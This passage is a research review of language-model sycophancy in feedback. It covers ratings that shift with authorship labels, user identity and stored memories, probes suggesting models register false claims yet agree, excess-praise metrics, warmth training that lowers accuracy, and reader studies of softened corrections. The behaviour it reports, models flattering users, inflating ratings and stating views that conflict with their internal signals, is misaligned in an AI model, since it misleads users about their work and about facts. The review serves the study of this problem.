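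## Whether a model holds a judgment other than the one it states

Asking a language model what it thought of an essay is less reliable than asking a teacher, because the model's answer can change with the wording of the question and may not be the opinion behind its feedback. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* notes that people would normally take a word like "stunning" to express the speaker's own taste. If the model has no settled opinion of a story, there is no opinion for readers to infer from its feedback.

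A researcher who wants to find the rating behind the reply about the short story could submit the story without saying who wrote it, or keep the user's message and ask for only a number. Repeating either request and averaging the answers would reduce chance variation. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text might contain a franker assessment. A researcher with access to the model's internal workings could also try to read the rating from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. These methods can give different answers about the same story.

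### Feedback that changes with the author

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked five AI assistants to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. They then repeated each request, adding a sentence in which the user said they had written the text, had not written it, liked it or disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether the new comments were more positive than the original ones. The comments were often more positive when the user said they had written or liked the text, and they became more negative when the user said they disliked it.

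*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) used the same method on Starling-LM, an open model. The model's comments became more positive for 70% of poems when the user liked them and for only 7% when the user disliked them. Both tests compared comments, so they can't show whether the model's opinion changed or only its tone. They measured how often comments became more positive, but not by how much.

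More recent models still adjust their feedback to the user. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested five Claude models, including Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5. In one session, a user described a painful event, such as losing a job, and asked for kindness, and the model wrote itself a note. In a later session with the note loaded, the model compared two poems, and the weaker one was presented as the user's. Sonnet 4.6 preferred the weaker poem in 55% of pairs, compared with 21% without a note. The increase was between 26 and 35 percentage points for every model.

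The user was presented as the author with or without the note, so this measures the effect of remembering the user's feelings and doesn't repeat Sharma and colleagues' test. Another model scored the feedback on the poems, so kinder wording could explain some of the change. But the notes also raised some one-word grades. On flawed mathematical proofs, graded on a four-step scale from "incorrect" to "correct", they raised Opus 4.7's grades by 0.18 of a step and Opus 4.8's by 0.11. The other three models showed no reliable increase. These changes are small, but a one-word grade contains no hedges or compliments, so asking for only a rating doesn't guarantee that it won't be softened.

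Notes from users who had suffered because of uncritical feedback had the opposite effect. With these notes, Opus 4.7 reported flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Those users wanted strictness, so finding fault may also have been a way to please them. Either way, the result is hard to explain if the model had a fixed opinion and varied only how kindly it stated it.

Labels can change a model's rating even when there is no user to please. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models scored identical selections 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when they were labeled as the model's own. Whether the selections really were the model's own made no significant difference. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) had 14 models choose between literary passages by people and by AI. Swapping the authorship labels shifted their choices by 25.8 percentage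 points, and the models' explanations gave opposite assessments of the same features.

Some labels have no effect. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that one model gave research papers an average score of 7.44 when the authors had prestigious affiliations, 7.38 when they had obscure ones and 7.43 when it had no information about them. A second model's scores were just as steady.

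Leaving out the author's name is therefore sensible, but it doesn't make the model's reading neutral. The model may still assume that the user wrote the story, and it can also respond to the style. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a model judged stories without information about their authors. It gave every AI-written story a perfect score for originality and several other qualities, and its scores differed significantly from those of human readers. A draft written with a chatbot's help might get a high rating for that reason alone.

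### How steady and how generous the ratings are

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models each mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam three times, returning only scores. Repeated marks for the same essay typically had a standard deviation of about 43 points out of 1,000, and averaging three attempts would reduce that to about 25.

Averaging doesn't correct a model that is consistently harsh or lenient. On a ten-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B's marks were on average 0.30 points higher than the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6's were 1.89 points lower, yet the two models' marks correlated about equally well with the human ones (0.50 and 0.53). Updates can also change a model's standards. Sonnet 4.6 marked the essays 1.33 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did.

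Because of these differences, a reader might correctly infer that a model would give a story a 5 and still not know whether that model gives 5s to decent stories or to bad ones.

Models don't always inflate their ratings. Eleven of Sunkavalli's 12 models marked the Brazilian essays more harshly than the human markers did, as did all 11 models that marked a second collection, in English. But Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) describes a study in which two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 undergraduate bioscience essays under four sets of instructions. Their average marks were higher than the human ones in all but one case. The studies used different models, instructions and human markers, any of which could explain the different results.

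Both studies found that models tended to mark weak essays too high and strong ones too low. Part of this pattern may be an artefact, because an essay can end up in the weakest group when a human marker was unusually hard on it, and a second marker would then tend to be kinder. Sunkavalli checked this with English essays that two trained people had marked, sorting the essays by one person's marks and comparing the models' marks with the other's. The pattern remained in two of the four sets of essays, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

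Where the pattern is real, a model may rate a bad story near the middle of the scale, and a lukewarm reply would accurately convey that rating.

Ratings of research papers also sometimes seem generous. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites evidence that reviewers at a 2024 machine-learning conference gave higher scores when they had AI assistance. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that model reviewers inflated the scores of papers written in a typical AI style. In the study of author affiliations, a model acting as editor was given pairs of reviews and matched the venue's real decisions 60.6% of the time. Accepting every paper with an average score of at least 6 would have matched them equally often.

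### What the written reasoning reveals

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions with and without a hint about which answer the user favoured. The models either answered at once or reasoned in writing first. Reasoning usually made them less likely to adopt the user's answer. On objective questions that Qwen 2.5 had answered correctly without a hint, the rate at which it adopted the user's answer fell from 38% to 8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and its rate rose from 8% to 17%.

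The models gave in more often on subjective questions, some of which involved critiques of texts. When they gave in, their reasoning often listed the advantages of the user's preferred option and ignored its drawbacks, so a reader would not find a franker opinion there. Even when the reasoning led a model away from the user's answer, it seldom mentioned the user's hint. In three open models, the internal preference between the answers also shifted during the reasoning, so a judgment read at the start could differ from one read at the end. Feng and colleagues tested fairly old models, and current ones may reason differently.

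A model's reasoning is better evidence when it contradicts the reply. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) has a coding scheme for models that answer questions about images, which flags reasoning that reaches the right answer and then switches to the user's wrong one without citing new visual evidence. Similarly, if a model rated the short story 3 in its reasoning and 6 in its reply, that would be good evidence of a withheld judgment. If it gave a 6 in both, the researcher would learn much less, because the model might have adjusted its reasoning to the user too.

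### Signals inside the model

Researchers can inspect the activations inside an open language model. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) used this to study models that agree with false claims. In 12 open models, a small set of attention heads, components that pass information between words, responded to false statements both when the model was assessing a statement on its own and when a user was pressing it to agree.

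Pandey then switched off these heads in a small model, Gemma 2 2B. Its rate of agreeing with users' false claims rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging facts barely changed (69% before, 70% after). Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway.

This is good evidence that a model can state something that conflicts with its internal signals, but it concerns facts. When Pandey repeated the analysis with contested opinions, many of the same heads were involved, but the direction of their activity was nearly unrelated to the one for false statements. Switching the heads off had small and inconsistent effects. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that factual and opinion sycophancy overlapped more inside Gemma 3 12B than inside Llama 3.1 8B, so whether the evidence extends to opinions may also depend on the model. A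 rating of a story is closer to an opinion than to a fact. The signal Pandey found separates true from false, so nobody could use it as it stands to distinguish a rating of 3 from a rating of 5.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) give a different picture of agreement in *When Truth Is Overridden*. Seven open models adopted a user's wrong answer to multiple-choice questions 63.7% of the time on average. The researchers estimated which answer Llama 3.1 8B would have given if it had stopped at each layer. A preference for the correct answer emerged in the later layers when the prompt left out the user's opinion, but a strong preference never formed when the opinion was included. This looks more like the user's opinion preventing the model from settling on the truth than the model reaching the truth and then discarding it, as the title suggests. The two studies can both be right, since a model could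 carry a signal that the user's claim is false without favouring the correct answer.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* is more directly relevant to softening. By changing a model's activations, the researchers could increase its praise for the user with little effect on whether it agreed with the user's claims, and could change its agreement with little effect on its praise. A model can evidently add compliments without changing its answer, which softening without inflation would require. However, the praise was for the user, such as "You are fantastic", and the questions were about arithmetic and simple facts. Praise for a story is part of the assessment, so it may be harder to separate from the judgment.

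### A withheld judgment or one made by the prompt

One view is that the model has a judgment and withholds it. Pandey's results support this for facts. So does *Pushback in a Haystack*, which finds that models correct false statements less often in ordinary requests than when asked to check them. If this view is right, a researcher only needs to find a question that the model will answer frankly.

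The other view is that the prompt partly creates the judgment. A model told that a user wrote a story may rate it differently from the start, without holding a lower rating that it doesn't state. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue something similar about factual errors in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They gave four recent models, including Claude Opus 5, questions with a false claim attached. The models also adopted false claims from sources other than the user, more often when the source seemed reliable.

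Shapira and colleagues then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. If the models had been agreeing just to please the user, they should have agreed less when the user couldn't see the answer, but the user's claim had about the same effect in both conditions. The researchers checked that the models understood who would see the answer. However, they also told the models in both conditions that only factual correctness would affect their score, which may have already weakened any tendency to please the user.

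A user's claim about a fact is at least weak evidence about that fact, but "I wrote this" is hardly evidence that a story is good. Knowing that the user wrote the story can reasonably change the standard, though, if the user is a beginner and the model judges the story as a first attempt. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) also warns against treating every change of answer as flattery, and links conformity to the model's uncertainty. A model may be less certain of a story's quality than of a country's capital.

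For ratings of quality, the evidence favours a moderate form of the second view. Labels and remembered feelings change even bare scores and choices, which is hard to reconcile with a single hidden rating. But the judgment clearly depends on the text as well as the prompt, since Sunkavalli's models gave fairly repeatable marks that correlated moderately with human ones. A model could still be withholding its judgment of a particular story, and a researcher would have to test for that.

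The two views have different consequences for measuring recovery. Suppose the researcher asks for one rating with no author named and another with the user's message included, and tells the model that the user won't see the second. The reader's total error relative to the first rating then splits in two:

guess − unnamed rating = (guess − private rating) + (private rating − unnamed rating)

In both columns of this invented example, the reader guesses 6 and the model gives the story 3 when no author is named.

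| | The model withholds its judgment | The prompt changes its judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Rating with no author named | 3 | 3 |
| Private rating with the user's message included | 3 | 5 |
| Reader's guess from the reply | 6 | 6 |
| Error due to wording | +3 | +1 |
| Change due to the user's message | 0 | +2 |

Plainer wording could remove all three points of error if the model withholds its judgment, but only one if the prompt changes that judgment. A researcher who treated the unnamed rating as the model's judgment would attribute all three points to the wording in both cases.

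### A working definition

For measuring recovery, the most defensible definition of a model's judgment is its average private rating in the same context as the feedback. To get these ratings, the researcher would keep everything the user had said about the work, tell the model that only an independent grader will see the answer, and ask for a number on a scale with a description of each level. Each request should go to a fresh copy of the conversation without the softened reply, because a model that has just praised a story might give a rating that matches the praise. The researcher should also use the same version of the model that wrote the feedback.

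Researchers can use this definition without settling whether a model has beliefs, and it separates errors of wording from errors of judgment. They should report the unnamed rating alongside the rating this definition uses, since the difference shows how far the user's message moved the rating. They can compare both with human ratings to see whether the model is harsh or lenient. For factual claims, the neutral-prompt rule in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* is still a better guide to what a model knows.

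The private rating might still not reflect the judgment behind the reply. The model might not respond as though the request were private, or the rating might come from a different process than the comments. Shapira and colleagues tested privacy only with factual questions, so the method needs to be tested on users' own writing. Such a test could check whether the private rating predicts which faults appear in the comments and how serious the comments make them out to be.

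The spread of the ratings matters as well as the average. If ten private requests about the short story all produce a 3 or a 4, a reader who guesses 6 has misread the model. If the ratings range from 2 to 7, the average may still be 4, but the model has no settled judgment for the reader to identify, and a reply of "4 out of 10" would suggest more certainty than the ratings support.

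## How language models word praise and criticism

A model's judgment is hard to determine, so researchers can supply one instead. They can tell a model that a speaker gave a poem 0 hearts out of 3, ask what the speaker would say, and see how the words change with the rating. Others have counted the praise in ordinary replies, or changed what a model knows about the user and compared the wording. None of these studies asked readers to guess a rating, so they describe the wording but not what readers would conclude from it.

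### Models in the poem experiment

Zhao and Hawkins gave 11 models the eight remarks from Yoon and colleagues' poem experiment and had each model choose a remark 30 times per scenario. They also added scenarios in which the speaker had no stated goal.

The larger models' choices were generally similar to people's. When the work deserved 0 hearts and the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind, Llama 3.3 70B, like people, preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad". Across all the scenarios, the rank correlation with people's choices was 0.75 for GPT-4o and only 0.11 for the small Llama 3.1 8B, though it was also low for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.41. People given the same rating and goal chose a variety of remarks, whereas a model usually chose the same one. That consistency could help a reader infer the rating, provided the model doesn't use the same remark for several ratings.

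When the speaker wanted only to be informative about poor work, people often said it "was bad", while models sometimes chose softer remarks. How closely the models matched people depends on the measure. For the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 70B, the ordinary correlation with people's choices fell from 0.92 when the speaker had both goals to 0.46 when the goal was only to inform, but the rank correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.86. When the goal was only to inform, the model seems to have ranked the remarks in roughly the same order as people did but chosen them in different proportions.

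Without a stated goal, GPT-4o made choices most like those it made when told to be informative, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices were most like those it made when told to be both informative and kind.

### What models write when they can write anything

In a second experiment, 156 people wrote replies to the scenarios, and so did GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Another 156 people compared the replies in pairs and preferred the model's reply to the person's in 66% of trials. The preference was strongest when the speaker wanted to be informative (72%) and weakest when the speaker had no stated goal (about 58%).

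Polite negations such as "wasn't terrible" were rare outside the multiple-choice format. Of 1,248 replies, 527 used "was" or "wasn't" with an adjective, and only 35 of those used a negation to be polite. For poor work, models often paired a compliment with a suggestion instead. About a poem that deserved 0 hearts, a model with both goals wrote that it "loved the effort" and saw "a lot of potential", but that the rhythm and flow "could use some improvement". About a poem that deserved 2 hearts, a model told to be informative wrote that it "liked most of it" but said there was "definitely room for improvement in a few places".

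Someone who read these two replies without the ratings could easily think the poems were about equally good. The different goals explain some of the extra warmth towards the worse poem. People were not necessarily clearer. One person told the writer of the 0-heart poem that she was talented and that the poem would be "superb" with more effort.

Zhao and Hawkins also sorted the polite phrases in each reply using Brown and Levinson's categories. Two models labeled the phrases first, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels. As ratings rose, people gave more compliments and used fewer hedges and other distancing phrases. Models also gave more compliments, but they kept hedging, particularly when told to be informative about work that deserved 2 or 3 hearts.

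Zhao and Hawkins worry that readers will take hedged praise as more negative than the model intended, a negative recovery error. This is plausible, since people told that they would "possibly" go deaf often thought the hedge was there out of tact. But the models' extra hedging was a fairly small departure from what people do, and the wording depended far more on the rating than on whether a person or a model wrote the reply. On a scale where 0 means an identical mix of polite strategies, replies to the worst and best work differed by 0.286, while people and models differed by 0.023.

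### Why matching replies to ratings is not recovery

One part of this experiment resembles a test of whether readers can recover the intended rating from a reply. Evaluators read a scenario and chose between a reply written for its rating and a reply written for a different rating. They chose the matching reply in about 76% of trials when models had written both replies, and 71% when people had.

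However, the evaluators could see the rating and only had to choose the words that suited it. An author who receives feedback sees only the words and must work out the rating, which is much harder. Almost anyone who was told that a poem deserved 0 hearts would choose the reply about rhythm and flow over one that called the poem magnificent. Someone who had read only the reply about rhythm and flow might guess 1 heart, or 2. The evaluators would also have been right half the time by guessing.

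The result shows that the models' wording varied with the rating, but not that readers know how it varies. As for the 66% preference, Zhao and Hawkins suspect that some evaluators paid little attention to the ratings and goals and picked whichever reply sounded nicer.

### What the fitted weights say about a model

Murthy and colleagues fitted the polite-speech equations to models' choices among the same eight remarks, this time with ratings from one to five stars. The fitted weights show how much a model's choices favour informing the listener, pleasing the listener and making a particular impression. As before, φ describes that impression, from wholly kind at 0 to wholly informative at 1.

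These weights summarise a model's choices but don't show that it has any such goals. The summary is also rough. On choices that Murthy and colleagues left out of the fitting, the equations had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 with random weights.

Models that reasoned before answering gave a more informative impression. φ was about 0.23 higher with a small amount of reasoning and 0.21 higher with a moderate amount, so the extra reasoning didn't raise it further. But the comparison was often between different models, such as GPT-4o without reasoning and o4-mini with it, so other differences in training might explain the increase. In Google's models, the weights on information, kindness and self-presentation didn't change significantly with reasoning.

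Instructions to make the listener feel good reduced the weight on information and sharply lowered φ, as one would expect. Less obviously, they mainly raised the weight on self-presentation. The models' choices were more like those of a speaker who wants to be seen as kind than those of one who only wants to please the listener. Murthy and colleagues suggest that this combination could be a sign of sycophancy, and it was more pronounced when the models reasoned. They have not yet checked this against models deliberately trained to flatter.

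Researchers trained two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on each of two collections of preferred responses, using two methods. The collection that emphasised accuracy and following instructions produced higher weights on information, while the one that emphasised being helpful and harmless produced higher weights on kindness. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the collection or the method, and Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama throughout. The training was brief, so longer training on different feedback might have made the two models more alike.

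Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the exact weights and correlations may not hold for current chatbots. The experiments also can't show how models word feedback when they assess the work themselves, because every model was given the rating.

### Praise beyond what the work deserves

Vennemeyer and colleagues had more recent models assess contributions from simulated users. These users ranged from five-year-olds to professors and offered answers to maths, chemistry and economics questions, arguments about moral problems, and supposedly profound statements.

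The researchers' measure of excess praise has three steps. First, another model gives each sentence of praise an intensity from 0 to 1, and the sum of these is the observed praise, P. Second, a formula estimates the warranted praise, W, from the quality of the contribution, V, and the quality expected of that user, E, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

W = 3.22 / (1 + e^(1.34 − 4.23(V − E)))

Third, any praise above this amount counts as excess:

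excess = max(0, P − W)

The researchers chose the constants to fit their judgments about which replies praised too much. Suppose a user offers a moral argument of quality 0.5, and the reply praises it in two sentences with intensities of 0.6 and 0.5, so P is 1.1.

| Quality expected of the user | Warranted praise | Excess praise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.55 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.88 |

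The same two sentences are fine for a beginner and excessive for an expert. The full method does this calculation separately for praise of the person, their reasoning or effort, and the result, then combines the excesses into one score. Each kind of praise gets its own full allowance, so, oddly, the reply to the middle user would have had no excess if it had split its praise equally between the argument and the thinking behind it, at 0.55 each.

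By this method, excessive praise appeared in 15.1% of GPT-5.4's responses, 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, 29.0% of Qwen3 30B's and 32.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. The rates were much higher for moral reasoning, reaching 67.7% for DeepSeek. The researchers also labelled a sample of GPT-5.4 and Claude responses by hand.

| Responses with excessive praise | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All topics, by formula | 15.1% | 12.0% |
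| All topics, by hand | 17.0% | 18.6% |
| Moral reasoning, by formula | 53.9% | 41.9% |
| Moral reasoning, by hand | 49.6% | 29.6% |
| Chemistry, by hand | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Economics, by hand | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The hand-made labels confirm the gap between moral reasoning and chemistry. But the two methods differ on which model overpraises more often, so the small difference between 15.1% and 12.0% is weak evidence about which model to trust for feedback on a short story.

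People also disagree about what counts as excessive. The formula scored an excessive reply higher than an acceptable one about 92% of the time when the researchers labelled the replies. The figure fell to 84% with labels from two experienced schoolteachers, still better than GPT-5.4's 70% when asked to judge the replies itself.

The models were especially prone to calling ordinary ideas insightful. One simulated user, a teacher, offered the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised its "poetic, contemplative quality". Simulated users like this one had said they found their own statements profound, which may have encouraged the praise. Asking for an opinion, as people who want feedback on a story are likely to do, also increased excessive praise. Adding "What do you think?" to the same contributions raised the rate from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude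 and from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen.

### How much the amount of praise reveals

*Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) found praise in all 35 pieces of feedback from each of seven models, so a student could not judge the quality of their work from the presence of praise alone. Each model corrected errors in at most 14% of its feedback but commented on the student's approach in at least 74%.

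The amount of praise is more informative. Vennemeyer and colleagues divided the replies into ten groups by how much praise was warranted. GPT-5.4's average praise rose from 0.43 in the lowest group to 1.87 in the highest, and Claude's rose from 0.51 to 2.06. Warranted praise rose much further, from 0.04 to 8.12. The researchers conclude that models compress their praise into a narrow range.

That comparison makes the compression look worse than it is. Warranted praise is an upper limit, so a model does nothing wrong by giving less. To reach 8.12, a reply would need at least nine sentences of the most intense praise possible, which few authors would want to read. The difference between groups matters more for recovery, and average praise was about four times higher in the top group than in the bottom one. Readers could use that difference if individual replies stayed close to their group's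 average, but the averages don't show how much the replies in each group varied.

### What happens when a model learns to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether developers can make a model warmer without changing its answers to factual questions. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. Then they trained five models on the rewritten responses and compared each with its original version.

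The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and about 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Nearly all the models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the errors were not simply due to a general loss of ability. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same conversations, accuracy mostly held steady or improved. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, also made them less accurate, but the effect was weaker and less consistent.

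Softening can become an error, as in an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's (2026) summary of the research. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models answer that this is a hoax. A warm model might drop the correction along with the blunt tone, calling coughing "an interesting response" and adding that it can "sometimes provide relief".

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and agreement often occur together in the human writing that models learn from, so training a model to show more of one may also increase the other. The responses that GPT-4o rewrote for training could also have contributed. The researchers checked a random sample of 50, and if GPT-4o weakened some corrections in the rest, the models would have learned to do the same.

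This matters for feedback because training a model to soften its criticism may also lead it to inflate its ratings, even though the two are distinct. A developer who wants a model to deliver a 3 out of 10 more gently might end up with one that rates the same story 5. But the experiment didn't test ratings of users' work, and its main results concern questions with known answers. The researchers also report early evidence that the warm models affirmed users too readily when giving personal advice.

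### Feedback that changes with the student

The user's identity can change the wording even when the work is identical. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, comment on 600 essays by 13- and 14-year-olds. They repeated each request with one added sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class", and looked for words that became more or less common.

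| Students compared | More common for the first | Less common for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Below and above academic standards | "should", "correct", "unclear" | "consider", "potential", "compelling" |
| Black and White | "great", "excellent", "powerful" | "should", "evidence", "unclear" |
| Female and male | "love", "wonderful", "appreciate" | "try", "specific", "explain" |
| Unmotivated and motivated | "let's", "great", "love" | "consider", "rephrasing", "correct" |

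Tan and colleagues conclude that Black, Hispanic, Asian and female students, along with those described as unmotivated or as having a learning disability, received more praise and less constructive criticism. Comments for Hispanic students also focused on correct English, much like comments for students still learning the language. The researchers base these conclusions on word counts and their own reading of the comments, and they didn't count how many faults the comments pointed out to each student.

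The sizes of the effects are also hard to interpret. For each description of the student, the researchers chose the 20 words that most distinguished the feedback, then measured how much more often those words appeared. Calling the student Black raised the share of such words from about 1.0% to 2.9%, and calling the student female raised it from 6.1% to 6.7%. The researchers were likely to find an increase because they had picked words that were more common in that same feedback. The large gap between the two effects is more informative than either figure alone.

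Sparks (2026), in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race*, illustrates the gender difference with two of the comments. The comment to a girl was "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!", while the comment to a boy advised him to provide more evidence from the article. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the first and GPT-4o wrote the second, so some of the contrast may be a difference between models.

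As The Hechinger Report points out, teachers are unlikely to tell an AI tool a student's race. When Tan and colleagues gave only a name, such as Lakisha or Emily, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Teachers might be more willing to mention that a student is struggling or unmotivated, and those descriptions changed the wording of the feedback. The share of distinctive words for unmotivated students rose from 5.8% to 10.1%.

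The word "consider" makes a model's opinion particularly hard to work out. Here, the models wrote "consider expanding on this thought" to students they had been told were strong, and "please fix the spelling error" to those they had been told were weak. Politeness theory predicts the opposite, that worse work will get softer wording. A student who read the gentle suggestion as tactful criticism of a poor essay would be mistaken.

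### Why praise that varies with the user is harder to interpret

If a model's wording depends on the user as well as the work, users can interpret the wording only if they also know how the model has classified them.

Suppose good and weak drafts are equally common, and a chatbot calls some of them "strong" at these invented rates.

| Who the model takes the user to be | Good drafts called "strong" | Weak drafts called "strong" | Chance that a "strong" draft is good |
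|---|---|---|---|
| An expert | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| A beginner | 95% | 85% | 53% |

An expert who reads "strong" has fairly good evidence about the draft, while a beginner has almost none. A user who thinks the model is equally likely to have put them in either group should put the chance at 62%, which is too low for an expert and too high for a beginner. Advice from other users could make this worse, because an expert could honestly tell a beginner that the chatbot's praise is reliable.

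Users may not know what the model is responding to, either. It could be a name, a remark about a lost job in an earlier conversation, or a teacher's description that the student never sees. Two students who compare comments on equally good essays might conclude that one essay was better, when the comments differed only because the model had been told that one student lacked motivation.

Removing excessive praise would not solve this. In the formula from Vennemeyer and colleagues, a beginner's argument with a quality of 0.5 warrants seven times as much praise as an expert's argument of the same quality. A model that followed the formula would never praise too much, but its praise would reflect how users had done compared with what the model expected of them. A beginner whose work scored 0.5 when the model expected 0.2 would get the same praise as someone whose work scored 0.9 when the model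 expected 0.6.

A teacher might reasonably praise a beginner for doing better than expected, since the student deserves encouragement. Such praise is less useful to a beginner deciding whether to send a story to a magazine, where the editor will compare it with everyone else's.

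## What readers take from softened model responses

Researchers have mostly tested what readers take from models' replies with questions of fact, where they can check whether people end up believing the right thing. The closest test of softened criticism is the experiment in *Pushback in a Haystack*, in which participants read real model replies that disagreed with a false statement, some more openly than others. Other experiments measured how well people judge a model's confidence, how they revise work with its help, and how much they like its replies.

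### Corrections nobody asked for

In the study, seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The statements came from exam questions, and each was included in an ordinary request from either a student preparing for an exam, who wanted search terms and study resources, or a professor, who wanted academic papers. Neither asked whether the statement was true, so the model had to offer any correction unprompted.

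The researchers then identified four types of phrase in the replies. The first two push back against the statement and the other two affirm it.

| Type of phrase | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | States that the claim is wrong or needs correcting | "is false" |
| Indirect pushback | Hedges, qualifies or offers an alternative | "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" |
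| Praise | Compliments the claim | "excellent and insightful" |
| Confirmation | Treats the claim as true, at least in part | "validates your finding" |

Models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies to these requests. About 45% of those replies, or 29.4% of all replies, also affirmed the statement they disagreed with. Gemini 2.5 Pro combined pushback and affirmation most often, in 60.1% of its replies.

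Mixed replies usually put the affirmation first. Suppose a student's request includes the claim that sunspots peak every hundred years, when the real cycle lasts about eleven. A mixed reply might call this a fascinating and important pattern, list several resources, and then mention that the length of the cycle "needs a minor adjustment". A student skimming for resources could easily miss the correction and still believe in the hundred-year cycle.

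Some replies returned to affirmation after the correction, making them compliment sandwiches. The researchers call the effect of this format an open question, and trials of it in feedback between people have had mixed results.

Corrections were also easy to miss because the replies were long. They averaged 46.7 lines, and only two or three contained any pushback. Even the annotators, who unlike ordinary readers were looking for pushback, overlooked some of it. While the researchers were developing their labels, two annotators often disagreed because one had missed a phrase that they then accepted as a valid example.

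How openly a model disagreed depended on who seemed to be behind the claim and on the language, so two users who made the same mistake could get quite different corrections. Models pushed back less against statements that the user attributed to a textbook than against those attributed to a friend, and students sometimes got explicit refutations more often than professors did. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most of the replies that pushed back did so only indirectly.

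### What people believed after reading

The researchers recruited 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese. Each person read five replies to the student's request and rated the accuracy of the statement before and after each reply, from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". All five statements were false. To hide the experiment's purpose, the researchers asked participants to pick the three best search terms from each reply.

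Each participant saw only one kind of reply: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved beliefs in the right direction.

| Ratings that marked the false statement as inaccurate after reading | English speakers | German speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect pushback | 28.7% | 28.6% |
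| Explicit refutation | 46.7% | 43.8% |

Explicit refutation worked better, but more than half of the ratings that followed it still didn't mark the statement as inaccurate. The researchers had chosen replies in which the correction appeared in the first fifth, so participants didn't have to read far to find it.

One possible reason is that participants were concentrating on the search terms. If so, readers may miss criticism of their own work less often than the experiment suggests, because an author who asks for an opinion of a story will be looking for one. But an author also has more reason to hope for a good opinion than these participants, who had no stake in the statements.

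Another possibility is that participants saw that the model disagreed but didn't believe it. They were asked how accurate the statement was, not how accurate the model thought it was, so someone who understood the correction and rejected it would count as a failure despite having recovered the model's view.

Directness may not explain the whole gap between the two rows. The researchers used real model replies instead of editing one reply into four versions. This kept the replies realistic, but those with explicit refutations may also have explained the error better. Each group had only about 25 people per language, so the percentages are rough.

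Among the Chinese speakers, by contrast, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback significantly changed beliefs. They may have been more used to disagreement that begins with a courtesy, but that wouldn't explain why explicit refutation had no significant effect. The Chinese group also had more formal education than the other two and read different statements, and with groups this small, the result could be partly chance. It is weak evidence about Chinese readers in general, but a good reason not to assume that the bluntest wording works best everywhere.

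None of the four groups read a compliment sandwich, so the experiment can't show whether a closing compliment makes a correction less effective. It also tested single factual claims, which a model can simply call false. A model that would rate a story 3 out of 10 can't convey that judgment as simply unless it states the rating.

### Making a model object sooner

The researchers also tried to get models to correct errors openly more often by starting each reply with "Wait a minute" and letting the model continue from there. People say "wait" when they stop to reconsider something, and some models seem to do the same. The two Qwen 3.5 models, which corrected errors almost as readily when the request wasn't about accuracy as when it was, used the word in over 95% of their written reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in 2.7%.

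The added phrase increased pushback against false statements. In English, it made some models push back as often as they did when a user asked outright whether the statement was true. The phrase also reduced praise and hedging but didn't always eliminate them.

The drawback was that models sometimes pushed back against true statements too. In feedback on a story, that would mean finding faults that aren't there, and an author who cut a good scene as a result would be worse off than one who got a vague compliment. The participants in the experiment read only replies written without the phrase, so whether it helps readers is still unknown.

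### How well people judge a model's confidence

Inferring a rating from feedback is similar to inferring how sure a model is of an answer, because in both cases the reader has to estimate an unseen number from the words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) could compare readers' estimates with the model's confidence because the probability that a model assigns to its chosen answer is available from its internal calculations.

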